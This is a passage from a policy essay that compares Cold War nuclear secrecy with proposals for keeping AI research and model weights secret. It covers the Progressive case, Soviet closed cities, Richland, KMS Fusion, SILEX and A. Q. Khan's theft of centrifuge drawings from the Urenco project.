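Warren was right that *H* is enormous, so even a small difference between the two chances could justify an injunction. But if other people could easily find and publish the same information, the difference might be close to zero. An argument from the size of *H* alone would also justify banning almost anything written about nuclear weapons.

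A newspaper article soon provided some evidence of how easily others could find the information. In a June 1979 talk recorded by MPR (1979), Knoll said that Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, had spent a week in public libraries in Milwaukee and in Waukegan, Illinois, and then published an article about thermonuclear weapons. Manning had not been in contact with the magazine. Knoll's lawyers told him that the court order forbade him even to say whether Manning was right. The magazine nevertheless submitted Manning's article as evidence in its appeal. Knoll was not a neutral witness, but the magazine would have had little reason to submit an article that got the main idea wrong.

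The injunction covered whatever parts of Morland's article the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data, so the defendants could not explain in public what they disagreed with. Knoll complained that this made it hard to tell people what the case was about.

### Why nobody knows whether born secrecy is constitutional

The government dropped the case before the appeal was decided, after another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November 1979, about eight months after Warren's first order.

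The lawsuit failed to keep the secret. It may even have helped spread the information, because the government's decision to sue showed everyone that a freelance writer had found something real. A quiet response might have left readers unsure whether to believe him. Officials who confront a publisher and prosecutors who charge a leaker both have to confirm what they want to hide.

The case also settled little law. Warren was a trial judge and his ruling was preliminary, so no other court has to follow it. Once the government withdrew, there was no dispute left for a higher court to resolve. Quist describes the case as the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. Mark and Scher have found no later ruling on whether born secrecy violates the First Amendment.

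The government has little reason to seek such a ruling. While the question is open, officials can point to the Act and expect most people to cooperate, as *Scientific American* did. If they lost in the Supreme Court, they would have much less to threaten people with. A private company also has reasons to avoid a test case, especially if it depends on government contracts or permits.

A court might also decide that the government can't stop an outsider from publishing but can prosecute him afterwards. It would probably be more sympathetic to restrictions on employees who had agreed to keep secrets in return for access than to restrictions on someone like Morland, who had agreed to nothing. Born secrecy is therefore legally weakest in its control over outsiders, which is also where it differs most from the other instruments.

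### Could an AI model contain Restricted Data?

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University argue that the Act may already apply to AI models. Since it covers weapons data regardless of origin, it would cover a bomb design that a model produced. A company whose model gave somebody workable instructions might then be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had put them together entirely from public sources. The government made the same argument against Morland.

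They also suggest that model weights themselves might be born secret if a user could extract nuclear information from them. If a company keeps its weights private, they say, it can filter what the model tells people, so perhaps only particular outputs would be secret. But once the company publishes the weights, users can remove the filters, and it can't take the weights back.

The criminal offences still require intent, or at least a reason to believe that someone will use the data to harm the United States or benefit a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could meet the lower standard by quoting AI companies' own warnings. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that its models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. They also think Warren more or less assumed the magazine had reason to expect harm once he had decided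 the article was dangerous. If courts did the same with AI, the companies that warned most openly about their models would be the easiest to prosecute, which would give them a strong incentive to keep quiet.

Zhang and Henderson are probably too confident in writing that there is a high chance of liability. Warren's ruling, the main precedent, was a temporary order from one trial judge, not a conviction. The 1998 rules would require a personal decision by the Secretary of Energy or the deputy, which makes sense for one laser process but is hard to imagine for a model that answers millions of questions a day. It's also unclear who communicates the data when a user works hard to get a model to break its rules.

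The argument is stronger for published weights that reliably give good answers about weapon design. The government could ask for an injunction before the release, and its claim that the harm would be irreversible would be more convincing than it was for a magazine article. The model would still have to contain information that readers could not easily find elsewhere.

A company that wants to check whether its model reveals weapons secrets needs someone with a clearance who can recognise a correct answer. Employees without a clearance who test the model might get answers that they have no right to possess. Informal conversations with the government may be enough for a handful of large developers, but Zhang and Henderson want a clear process, with published thresholds, for smaller developers too.

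They end by doubting that restricting information is the right approach at all. Morland worked from public sources. They write that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, did the same when he designed a bomb on paper in 1976, and that the government then classified his work. If AI models make such work common, it may be more useful to control what people need to turn a design into a weapon. For nuclear weapons that means plutonium and enriched uranium, which the government has guarded since 1946.

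### A born-secret category for AI research

Mark and Scher examine a more ambitious proposal, which would treat AI research like nuclear research. Officials could classify AI research methods, including those that private companies develop, and punish people who published them. Mark and Scher do not specifically argue that this should be a priority, but they regard the Atomic Energy Act as a workable precedent.

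Congress would have to pass a new law, because no existing agency has clear authority over AI research. The Supreme Court now expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. Presidents have some emergency powers over industry under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but Mark and Scher think those powers are poorly suited to this purpose, because Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep research secret.

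The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. An order forbidding researchers to publish would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In the Progressive case, Judge Warren could rely on the known effects of hydrogen bombs. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought courts would want similarly hard evidence about AI and would not accept speculation, even about human extinction.

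The protection would vary among the things a company wants to keep secret. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat training algorithms as speech, since people write, read and discuss them. They rely partly on a 1990s case in which a mathematician named Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. A district court accepted that his program was a form of speech. Model weights are different because they are machine instructions that no human can read in any ordinary sense.

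If that's correct, the government would find weights the easiest to restrict and algorithmic secrets the hardest. But algorithmic secrets most need legal protection, because a company can't lock them up as it already can with weights.

The comparison with nuclear research has another weakness, which Mark and Scher acknowledge. Someone who learned a weapon secret still needed material that was almost impossible to obtain. AI development also needs expensive equipment, but the barriers are much lower, and people can share research and start experimenting on a personal computer. A leaked secret would therefore be useful to more people, so enforcement would have to be better than it was for nuclear weapons.

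### Can AI research be defined as narrowly as weapons data?

Like AI, the subject of the 1946 definition of Restricted Data was broad. The definition covered power stations as well as bombs, and Congress chose it after failing to separate dangerous technical information from basic science. The category shrank only because officials spent decades removing information from it.

Officials could release nuclear information gradually because the government started with nearly all the secrets and owned the industry. Much AI research, by contrast, is already public or in private hands. A law covering "all data concerning the design, training or use of advanced AI models" would take in university courses, product manuals and a large body of published work. Most people in the field would risk breaking it, and officials would have to release almost everything before students and companies could resume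 work.

A narrower definition could be based on effects, covering any method that greatly improves a model's dangerous abilities. But researchers often can't know whether a method does this until they have run the experiment, and by then they may have discussed the idea with colleagues for months. Many methods also improve harmless and dangerous abilities together. Officials would have to keep revising the threshold as models improved. According to Mark and Scher, the ordinary reviews and public comment period for a major federal rule can take up to about eight months, on top of the time needed to write it, although Congress could grant exemptions.

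Another option is to cover research that uses more than a certain amount of computing power, which inspectors could check fairly easily. But a researcher may discover a method in an experiment too small for anyone to think of restricting, and the method's importance may become clear only when a company applies it to a large model.

The most workable boundary would probably be drawn around the companies themselves. Congress could make it a crime for present and former staff of a few named developers to disclose those developers' unpublished methods. This would resemble the Act's offence for contractors' employees, which is punishable only by a fine, though the new offence might also carry a prison term. It would add criminal penalties designed for national security to the trade-secret law that companies already use. It would also avoid most of the First Amendment problem, because it would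 apply to people who had accepted secrecy as a condition of the job.

Such a law would not include born secrecy, however. A university researcher who independently discovered the same method could publish it, and so could a rival company outside the scheme. With several companies and many academics working on similar problems, independent discovery may be how most algorithmic secrets get out. Congress could extend the ban to everyone in the United States, which would bring a constitutional fight, but it would still have no power over a laboratory abroad, much as Szilard had none over the French physicists in 1939.

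## Soviet closed cities: control over where workers lived

The Atomic Energy Act threatened to punish Americans who passed on nuclear secrets. The Soviet Union also tried to cut its nuclear workers off from anyone they might tell by housing them in closed cities. The United States had fenced Los Alamos and gated Oak Ridge, but the Soviet Union built ten closed cities and kept them sealed for over forty years.

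### Two of the ten cities

Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, designed the weapons. *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) dates its founding to 13 April 1946, on the lands of a former monastery about 400 kilometres from Moscow. Design work began in spring 1947. Security forces began setting up the perimeter that summer, and by 1948 the city was completely isolated. In 1999 it had about 83,000 people, of whom 18,000 worked at the design institute and a few thousand more at a factory that assembled warheads.

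Chelyabinsk-40, now called Ozersk, produced the plutonium. It lies in the southern Urals and dates from 1948, when its first reactor started up. By 1999 it had about 88,000 people, 12,000 of whom worked at the nuclear plant.

Bukharin and colleagues put the population of the ten cities at about 750,000 in 1999. Russia's atomic energy ministry later estimated 760,000, though NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* gives only 600,000. The total was probably similar when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, since there is little sign of a mass departure afterwards.

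Most residents of the closed cities did no nuclear work. About 130,000 had jobs at the nuclear facilities, so the state enclosed nearly six people for every nuclear worker there. The whole Soviet nuclear complex employed over a million people in the late 1980s, so most of its workers lived outside the closed cities. This suggests that even a police state found it practical to enclose only the most sensitive part of its nuclear workforce.

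### Fences, false addresses and vetting

Each city occupies a restricted area inside a double fence, guarded by interior ministry troops. The nuclear plants inside that area have their own fences and patrols. People needed a pass to enter and, during the Soviet period, official permission to leave. *Nuclear Cities Face Uncertainty* (Widener, 2001) reports that residents once could not even leave to visit their families.

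The Soviet government left closed cities off maps and referred to each one by a postal number and the name of another city, usually 50 to 100 kilometres away. Sarov's code name, for example, came from Arzamas, an ordinary town 75 kilometres away.

Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, argues that the closed cities adopted the physical isolation and misleading language of the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps. He cites an April 1948 order that changed how people in Ozersk addressed their mail. A month later, the interior ministry gave code names to a group of special prison camps. The historian Kate Brown thinks the planners copied Los Alamos, where even babies had passes. Both could be right, because Beria had run the camps before he took charge of the bomb project.

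Leaving the cities off maps probably hid them from Soviet citizens much better than from the United States. American Corona spy satellites photographed them between 1960 and 1972. The perimeters are often clearly visible, as are most of the plutonium and uranium plants, although warhead factories are harder to recognise and one plutonium plant was underground. American analysts at the time may have understood less from the photographs than Bukharin and colleagues, who could check them against Russian memoirs. Ordinary Russians had no such photographs, and their government did not officially acknowledge the cities until 1992.

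Workers also needed a security clearance. Officials near Ozersk treated the local Muslim minorities, Bashkirs and Tatars, as security threats and did not hire them. Excluding a whole ethnic group is easy to administer, but it doesn't help officials judge whether the remaining people can be trusted.

Prisoners and soldiers built the cities and did some of the most dangerous work at Ozersk, such as digging trenches in radioactive ground and repairing highly contaminated pipes. A private employer that truthfully disclosed the risks could hardly have found volunteers for such work.

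### Privilege, and the comparison with Richland

The permanent staff lived much better. They had higher pay, a better choice of food and usually free housing, which helped the cities attract top graduates from the country's best universities (Tikhonov 2001, *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*). Stalin reportedly told Igor Kurchatov, the project's chief physicist, that the country was "not so poor that a few can't live well".

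In *Plutopia*, her history of Ozersk and Richland, Brown argues that the best way for managers to keep the plants secure was to make workers comfortable. Richland housed the workers of the Hanford plutonium plant. Single men who drank and fought had done much of the building at both sites. Managers worried about what such men might do inside a plutonium plant, so they recruited working-class couples with children and gave them good homes. These families knew what they would lose if they had to move to one of the poorer towns nearby.

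The table draws on Brown's account, including the interview in the Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017).

| | Ozersk | Richland |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the town | The Soviet state | DuPont, then General Electric, on federal property |
| Who could live there | Plant staff and their families, with passes | Plant staff and their families |
| Local politics | No local Communist Party | No elections |
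| Main attractions | Wages 30% above those of nearby workers, good schools, shops stocked like those of Moscow's leaders | Subsidised family homes with modern appliances |
| Groups kept out | Bashkirs and Tatars | African Americans (until 1951) and Mexican Americans |
| Who did the dirtiest jobs | Soldiers and prisoners | Migrant minority workers and soldiers |
| Insiders known to have exposed the pollution | One KGB agent in four decades | None until the 1980s |

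Both plants released large amounts of radioactive waste, and hardly anybody who worked there told the public. It's impossible to say how much of the silence in Ozersk was due to comfort, because anyone who wanted to talk also faced the secret police, a guarded fence and a censored press.

Richland is more informative because its residents had come by choice, could quit and move away, and lived in a country with a free press. Their silence suggests that the Soviet controls on movement weren't necessary to keep a plant's pollution secret. But privilege may not have been enough on its own, because Richland's workers also had security clearances and faced prosecution for revealing nuclear secrets, and many of them probably didn't know how much radiation was escaping.

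Whistleblowing was rare. If Ozersk had 12,000 nuclear workers throughout four decades, they add up to 480,000 person-years, and one whistleblower in that time is a rate of about 0.0002% a year. That is roughly a six-hundredth of the estimated rate of spying at Los Alamos. The comparison is imperfect because Brown was counting people who went public about pollution, and a worker who secretly sold a weapon design to a foreign government might never have appeared in her sources.

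To see how privilege and punishment work together, suppose that somebody offers a worker a sum *G* for a secret. The worker has a chance *d* of being caught. If caught, they lose the extra value of their job and home, *L*, and receive a punishment equivalent to losing a sum *P*. A worker who cares only about money and punishment will refuse if:

*d* × (*L* + *P*) > *G*

For example, a worker who earns 30% more than people outside and has twenty years left in the job would lose the equivalent of six years' ordinary wages (20 × 0.3). If the chance of being caught is 50%, an offer would have to exceed three years' ordinary wages to tempt the worker, even with no punishment. Free housing and full shops raise *L*, and the secret police raise *d* and *P*. None of this would have stopped Klaus Fuchs or Theodore Hall, who spied for political reasons.

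Coercion probably mattered most in the early years and for jobs that nobody would have chosen. By the end, many residents saw the fence as a benefit. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the people of Ozersk voted to keep their fences and guards. Bukharin and colleagues found that residents across the closed cities wanted to stay separate from the surrounding regions, mainly for protection against crime.

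### Contamination that nobody outside knew about

The Ozersk plant began releasing radioactive waste into the Techa, a slow river, in 1949. In 1950 it introduced a process meant to clean the most radioactive waste so that less would have to go into storage tanks. Staff discovered only in July 1951 that the process didn't work. Leaks in the pipes that cooled the tanks had also been contaminating the river, and nobody had been monitoring them.

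By 1956 the plant had discharged about 2.75 million curies of radioactivity into the Techa. About 28,000 people lived downstream, and many of them drank the water, washed in it and used it on their farms. The authorities did not tell them about the waste. From October 1951 the plant sent waste from its plutonium separation works to nearby Lake Karachay, which held 120 million curies by 1990.

On 29 September 1957 a waste tank exploded, releasing about 20 million curies of radioactivity and contaminating between 15,000 and 23,000 square kilometres, much of it only lightly. A week later the authorities began evacuating some 10,000 people without telling them why. The accident is usually called the Kyshtym disaster, after a town about 15 kilometres away, because Ozersk did not appear on maps.

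Brown estimates that Ozersk and Hanford each released about 350 million curies, compared with 50 to 100 million from the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986. The Ozersk estimate looks high, because Bukharin and colleagues give figures that total about 143 million curies for the river, the lake and the explosion, with most of that in the lake. That total is still higher than the Chernobyl figure, but radioactivity in a lake reaches fewer people than the same amount blown across a continent.

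The rush to produce plutonium encouraged shortcuts in both countries. Both plants sometimes processed used reactor fuel before it had cooled for the recommended 90 days, which released much more radioactive iodine. Secrecy didn't make the tank explode, but it meant that people downstream could not avoid the river or demand that the plant stop using it. It also protected managers from outside experts who might have noticed the failed process sooner.

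Secrecy also makes the harm hard to measure. Soviet doctors examined people along the Techa every year, and Brown says the state was willing to study them partly because it could suppress the results. She reports that 97% of people in these communities have some chronic health problem, but that figure is hard to interpret without data from similar villages on clean rivers. Thousands of temporary workers at both plants went unmonitored and then moved away, so nobody can trace what happened to them.

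### When the state stopped paying

The arrangement broke down in the 1990s. Russia's budget for its nuclear weapons facilities fell to a seventh of its level a decade earlier, according to Widener, and nuclear experts sometimes went months without pay. Residents grew food in their gardens because the shops were often bare.

Tikhonov surveyed staff in five of the nuclear cities, including Sarov. More than 62% earned less than $50 a month, and 58% of the experts had taken second jobs. About 14% wanted to work abroad, and 6% were interested in moving "any place at all". If that 6% applied to all 122,000 people in the cities' main nuclear enterprises, there would be about 7,000 potential emigrants. But the survey covered only half the cities, and people who wanted to leave were not necessarily willing to build bombs for another country.

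In the formula, *L* had fallen close to zero, so a much smaller offer could be tempting. Western governments feared that scientists would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the Russian authorities took a group of missile experts off a plane that was about to leave Moscow for North Korea. They came from Miass, a missile-making city with fewer restrictions than the nuclear cities. Tikhonov's report found no concrete evidence of other attempts, but a scientist could also send information abroad by phone, fax or computer, which would have been much harder to detect.

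Foreign governments tried to replace some of the missing money. In November 1992 they set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Its sponsors included the United States, the European Union and Japan. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the US government had spent over $40 million since 1994 on projects involving weapons institutes in Sarov and two other closed cities. Another GAO report says the programme employed thousands of scientists across the former Soviet Union.

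A second American programme, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, did much worse. It began in 1998 and aimed to create civilian jobs inside the cities, where Russian officials said they needed 30,000 to 50,000. By December 2000 it had spent $15.9 million, about 70% of it in the United States, and its projects employed about 370 people. Many worked on the projects only part-time, and most of the scientists involved were still doing weapons work for the Russian government.

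The scientists' continued weapons work undermined the aim of shrinking Russia's nuclear industry, but it mattered less for secrecy, because a scientist with a second income had less reason to sell what he knew. Giving all 122,000 nuclear employees an extra $50 a month would have been a cheap way to double most people's pay, at about $73 million a year. However, it would have created no new jobs, and Congress might well have refused to subsidise people still building Russian weapons.

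It is unclear whether the grants kept many scientists from leaving. Patriotism, family ties and the remaining border controls may have mattered more. The authorities stopped the group from Miass after it had reached the plane, so the Russian state could still control departures at a time when it could no longer pay its scientists properly.

### What a private employer could copy

The ten nuclear cities are still closed. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* counts 38 closed territories of all kinds in January 2021, and says that even Russians have to apply for a permit and give a reason for visiting. People without a permit sometimes get in through holes in the fence, risking a fine and expulsion, according to an article quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Sarov has grown to about 93,000 people, and Ozersk has shrunk to about 75,000.

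The method could be applied to a large workforce, since it covered hundreds of thousands of people, but it depended on the powers of a state. Only a government could remove a city from maps, forbid residents to leave, use prisoners as labour or stop newspapers from reporting an explosion. A company can fence its own property, but it can't lawfully keep employees inside.

An employer with enough money could copy much of the rest. DuPont and General Electric ran Richland, and they could have offered the same houses on company land if someone other than the federal government had paid. A company can reserve homes for its staff and pay them more than they would earn elsewhere. It would also have to pay to house their families and the people who teach, treat and feed them. Some proposals envisage isolated sites for AI researchers. At the Soviet ratio of residents to nuclear workers, a site for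 5,000 researchers would need a town of about 29,000 people.

Privilege would probably also be less effective for AI researchers than it was in Ozersk or Richland. Soviet workers compared their homes with those in poor regions where the shops had little to sell, and many of Richland's first residents remembered the Depression. AI researchers can compare their jobs with other well-paid ones. If a rival company matches their pay without requiring them to live behind a fence, they lose very little by leaving.

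A company that relied on pay would also be vulnerable if it ran out of money. Its former employees would still remember its algorithmic secrets, and unless the state restricted their travel, they could leave the country to join a foreign competitor.

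## Private employers in nuclear work: wartime contractors, KMS Fusion, Urenco and SILEX

The Soviet state employed its nuclear workers, housed them and decided whether they could leave town. In the United States, private firms and universities employed most of the people who made the first atomic bombs. The government still controlled secrecy at their sites, and it later tried to control companies that received no government money. Those companies are the better test of how far nuclear secrecy depended on the state paying for the work.

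### Who decided what at a contractor's plant

The government owned Los Alamos, Hanford and the main Oak Ridge plants, but contractors (the University of California, DuPont, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide) ran and staffed them. Quist notes that such rigorous control of information had never before covered many employees of private companies and universities.

The contractors hired, trained and supervised people, but they made few of the decisions that mattered most for secrecy. The government owned the buildings, paid the bills, set the security rules and decided who could have a clearance. A contractor could hire someone the government refused to clear, but it couldn't give that person secret work. The government was also the only possible customer for the contractors' plutonium or enriched uranium.

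These workers were therefore private employees only in a narrow sense. When the government bought uranium, it also required secrecy, and the firms passed its conditions on to their staff.

### Nowhere else to go

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material and control over its production, so no private company could run its own enrichment plant or build a business around reactors.

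Universities offered only a limited way to work without a clearance. The AEC gradually opened basic research to people without clearances, but its August 1948 rules still excluded fission, weapons and the properties of elements heavier than thorium. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, wrote in an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that these exclusions effectively ruled out unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

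A reactor engineer who lost a clearance therefore had almost no other employers in the field. People with broader skills depended less on a clearance. J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his in 1954 but remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a job that didn't require one.

In the formula used for the Soviet closed cities, *L* was what a worker would lose by being dismissed. A worker paid 30% above the ordinary wage, with twenty years left in the job, stood to lose about six years' ordinary wages. An engineer with only one possible employer would lose just as much, but one who could get the same pay from a rival after a three-month search would lose only about four months' ordinary wages (0.25 × 1.3 years).

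In the extreme case, a second employer would thus reduce *L* by a factor of about eighteen. The reduction would be smaller if the rival hesitated to hire someone who had lost a job for leaking, as it might. But the government's monopoly clearly made dismissal a more serious threat, without requiring fences or higher wages.

### Companies ask for the secrets

The monopoly weakened because companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. In 1951 the AEC began letting firms join study groups, and by December 1954 there were eighteen. The 1954 Act did not expressly provide for giving companies secrets for commercial use, so the AEC used its administrative powers to set up the Access Permit Program in April 1955. A firm with a permit could use secret information about civilian nuclear technology in its own business. In return, it accepted the AEC's classification and security rules.

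Permits let the government impose secrecy in exchange for information, without paying for the work. The weakness was that a company could turn down the information.

This became a real concern in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that enriches uranium. Private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and the AEC didn't want American firms to fall behind them. But a centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide, so the technology could also help another country build a bomb.

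The AEC's staff suggested giving permits to companies that shared their technical data with the government and licensed their inventions to it for royalties. But they realised that a company that didn't want the AEC's information would escape these conditions. In April 1961 the AEC extended its permit rules to private centrifuge work, whether or not the company wanted government secrets.

By 1963 some companies were developing devices for non-nuclear purposes that could also help produce weapons material. Many of the scientists and engineers involved had worked on secret AEC projects. The staff feared that declassifying such devices would encourage others to take their ideas to private industry.

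The AEC then spent five years trying to write a rule for what it called Private Restricted Data. It had been unsure from the beginning whether its powers covered private work. In 1947 the Attorney General advised that Congress probably meant to cover it and that a few extra words in the Act would remove any doubt, but Congress never added them.

In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, argued that the Act gave the AEC power over secrets mainly through contracts and licences, so a company with neither might be outside its control. The AEC's own lawyer admitted that the argument had substantial merit, although he thought Congress had intended to protect the secret of the bomb wherever it arose. The New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile support" for restricting private individuals. The Justice Department eventually accepted a version of the rule without criminal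 penalties, but the commissioners still had doubts in January 1969 and never issued it.

Companies raised a more practical objection. To get permission to share their own discoveries, they would have to give the AEC commercially valuable information, and in their experience the AEC hadn't always kept such information from competitors. AI companies would probably have the same worry about submitting their training methods to a government office.

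The AEC returned to the no-cost contract, which it had used in the 1950s. A company that signed one kept its own staff and investors and received no government money, but the contract gave the AEC a legal basis for controlling who could learn its secrets. The AEC's legal office had earlier called requiring such contracts "very unorthodox" because officials would have to negotiate terms with each company instead of applying one rule to all. But a signed contract avoided the question of whether the Act covered someone who had made no agreement.

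### KMS Fusion

The no-cost contract was a response to companies like KMS Fusion. In 1968 the AEC sent Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, to a Soviet conference on nuclear fusion. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as in the sun and hydrogen bombs. Brueckner's calculations suggested that lasers could compress a pellet of fuel until it fused, which might one day run a power station. He took the idea to Keeve Siegel, a former physics professor who ran KMS Industries.

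Brueckner had advised Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. When he told the government about his results in October 1969, officials ordered him and Siegel to stop because the idea was too similar to the bomb's secret design. According to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), a report on a talk by Wellerstein, officials suspected him of profiting from knowledge he had gained as a government contractor. They also threatened him with jail.

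Government scientists at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had been working on laser fusion since 1960, and a Los Alamos physicist accused Brueckner of stealing the idea. Almost forty years later, in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner said he hadn't known about the government's work, but he accepted that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb had in some way affected his early designs.

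That account seems fair, and confidentiality agreements can't really solve the problem it describes. Knowledge "walks around with people", as Wellerstein put it in his talk, and a person who has learned how one design works can't approach a related problem as if they had never seen that design.

Siegel and Brueckner appealed to the AEC, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, let them continue. Brueckner remembered the AEC as strict but reasonable and thought the dispute had delayed them by only a few months. Wellerstein writes that letters from the time give a different impression.

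KMS Fusion later employed about forty scientists in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with money from Siegel and an oil company. Brueckner's papers suggest that the scientists had to be American citizens who had never worked on military laser projects, though he didn't remember these conditions. Many other technical people wrote asking to join, so secrecy doesn't seem to have put them off. Brueckner thought the prospect of a small fusion reactor excited them.

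Private investors paid for secret research in a private laboratory, but the government still controlled what the company could reveal. The AEC also ran a competing programme, and its secrecy decisions affected which programme had the advantage. A secrecy order covered Brueckner's patent application for his fuel pellets from October 1970. In May 1972, while the order was still in force, the government let John Nuckolls of Livermore describe laser fusion at a public conference. He published the basic method in *Nature* that September, and KMS lost much of its lead as a result.

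Scienceline presents Nuckolls's talk as the government's response to Siegel, who had been leaking information to the press and complaining that officials were trying to silence his company. Siegel couldn't be relied on to keep the secret because he needed publicity for a risky venture.

Such secrecy orders were fairly common. In 1980 the Department of Energy was responsible for 76 of them on privately owned patent applications. Inventors could ask for compensation but seldom did. The House Committee on Government Operations counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, or roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders. The board that heard nuclear claims had considered only two that involved secrecy orders. It rejected one and settled the other for $120,000.

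KMS probably failed mainly because of the physics. Brueckner had calculated that about a kilojoule of laser energy would ignite a pellet, and that figure turned out to be a thousand times too low. The company reported fusion neutrons in 1974, but Brueckner left that year. Siegel suffered a fatal stroke in 1975 while testifying to Congress to seek government support.

The government declassified most of its research in this field in the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Attitudes to private fusion companies have since changed a great deal. In August 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced an agreement to collaborate with one of them, Pacific Fusion (NNSA, 2026).

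### SILEX

The owners of SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, accepted secrecy much more readily. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing the process since 1992. USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996, according to the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). When the Secretary of Energy classified parts of the process in June 2001, an official called the procedure "non-adversarial". Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that the owners did not plan to contest the decision.

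They had commercial reasons to cooperate. The technology was most valuable if somebody could use it in the United States, and building an enrichment plant there required the government's permission. Silex says the American and Australian governments signed an agreement in May 2000 to make this possible. Both governments classified the technology the following year.

An enrichment business also needs uranium, and in 2016 Global Laser Enrichment, the joint venture that holds the licence, agreed to buy over 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Department of Energy. Silex owns 51% of the venture, and Cameco, a uranium producer, owns the rest. Defying the government would have put the company at odds with both its regulator and its main supplier.

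Classification didn't prevent commercial development, but progress has been slow. The technology didn't reach the sixth of the Department of Energy's nine levels of readiness until October 2025. It's hard to say how much secrecy slowed it, because laser enrichment would have been difficult and expensive anyway.

Secrecy News described SILEX as the only privately generated information the government had classified under the Act. It published a correction after the department's director of classification recalled another laser enrichment process and one of his predecessors mentioned KMS. The director also pointed to a 1972 public notice in which the AEC told anyone working on isotope separation to report a process once they had shown it worked. Officials could then tell them what to keep secret. This was more practical than expecting inventors to interpret the legal definition of Restricted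 Data, though it still relied on them to come forward.

### Khan and the subcontractor

A far more damaging failure happened in the Netherlands. Urenco is a consortium that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany formed to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and one of its plants is at Almelo. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the 1970s for FDO, an Amsterdam firm that did engineering work for the project. He left for Pakistan around the end of 1975 and took centrifuge information with him. In 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear secrets to countries including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

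FDO had security rules. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer there, underwent a security investigation before working with information about enrichment equipment. In the Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo for the Dutch interior minister, officials tried to establish how he had reported Khan and what happened to him as a result.

Veerman said that in mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice made anonymous calls to a director's secretary at FDO's parent company to report suspicions about a foreign colleague. As far as he could tell, nobody acted on the first call. In 1976 he told his manager he was surprised that this colleague came into contact with such sensitive information. He kept his remarks general because he knew the manager and Khan were on good terms.

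The parent company's directors met Veerman only in September 1976, after it was clear that Khan wasn't coming back. An officer of the Dutch security service attended the meeting. The next year Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph state secrets. Veerman later told the security service that someone at the firm had warned him that the letter would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it, and that it would be better to burn it.

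In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, saying it didn't have enough work, and he lost his job the following July. The Dutch national ombudsman decided in 1986 that the dismissal wasn't directly related to what Veerman had told the security service. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his reports were connected with the dismissal. Both findings could be right, because he had also embarrassed the company by reporting Khan internally.

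It's less certain how much the company knew while Khan was still there. A government inquiry in 1979 dated Veerman's warning to September 1976, about nine months after Khan left. The Dutch interior ministry accepts that Veerman made the calls in 1975 but couldn't establish whether he named Khan. If he didn't, the company had less to act on than his story suggests.

Several controls failed at once. Khan seems to have had access to far more than his own share of the work. The Dutch radio programme Argos, in a text archived by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), reported that he had taken much more advanced technology than the public knew. It quoted the secret government inquiry, which found that he had access to all of FDO's knowledge. A need-to-know rule inside the firm would have limited the damage even if nobody had suspected him.

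Physical security at Almelo could protect the centrifuges there, but not the drawings kept elsewhere. A subcontractor in Amsterdam had the drawings too, and Khan had some of them at home, if Veerman was right.

FDO had commercial reasons not to investigate Khan closely. The Dutch authorities later investigated the company for sending parts to Pakistan at his request while he was supposedly there on holiday. A company in that position is badly placed to investigate the employee who asked for the parts.

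The governments were slow as well. In 1980 a member of the British Parliament asked the Prime Minister why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the breach (Hansard, 1980). By then, Urenco's three-government committee had decided that security depended on applying the existing rules thoroughly (Hansard, 1979). It agreed to monitor them more closely and to require regular reports. The committee evidently thought the rules were adequate but nobody had been checking them well enough.

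The Dutch government also kept much of the failure secret. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, parliament received a version of the inquiry that left out the most advanced technology Khan had obtained. The original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), became public only in December 2005. The secrecy may have protected the rest of the technology, but it also shielded the officials and companies responsible for the breach from criticism.

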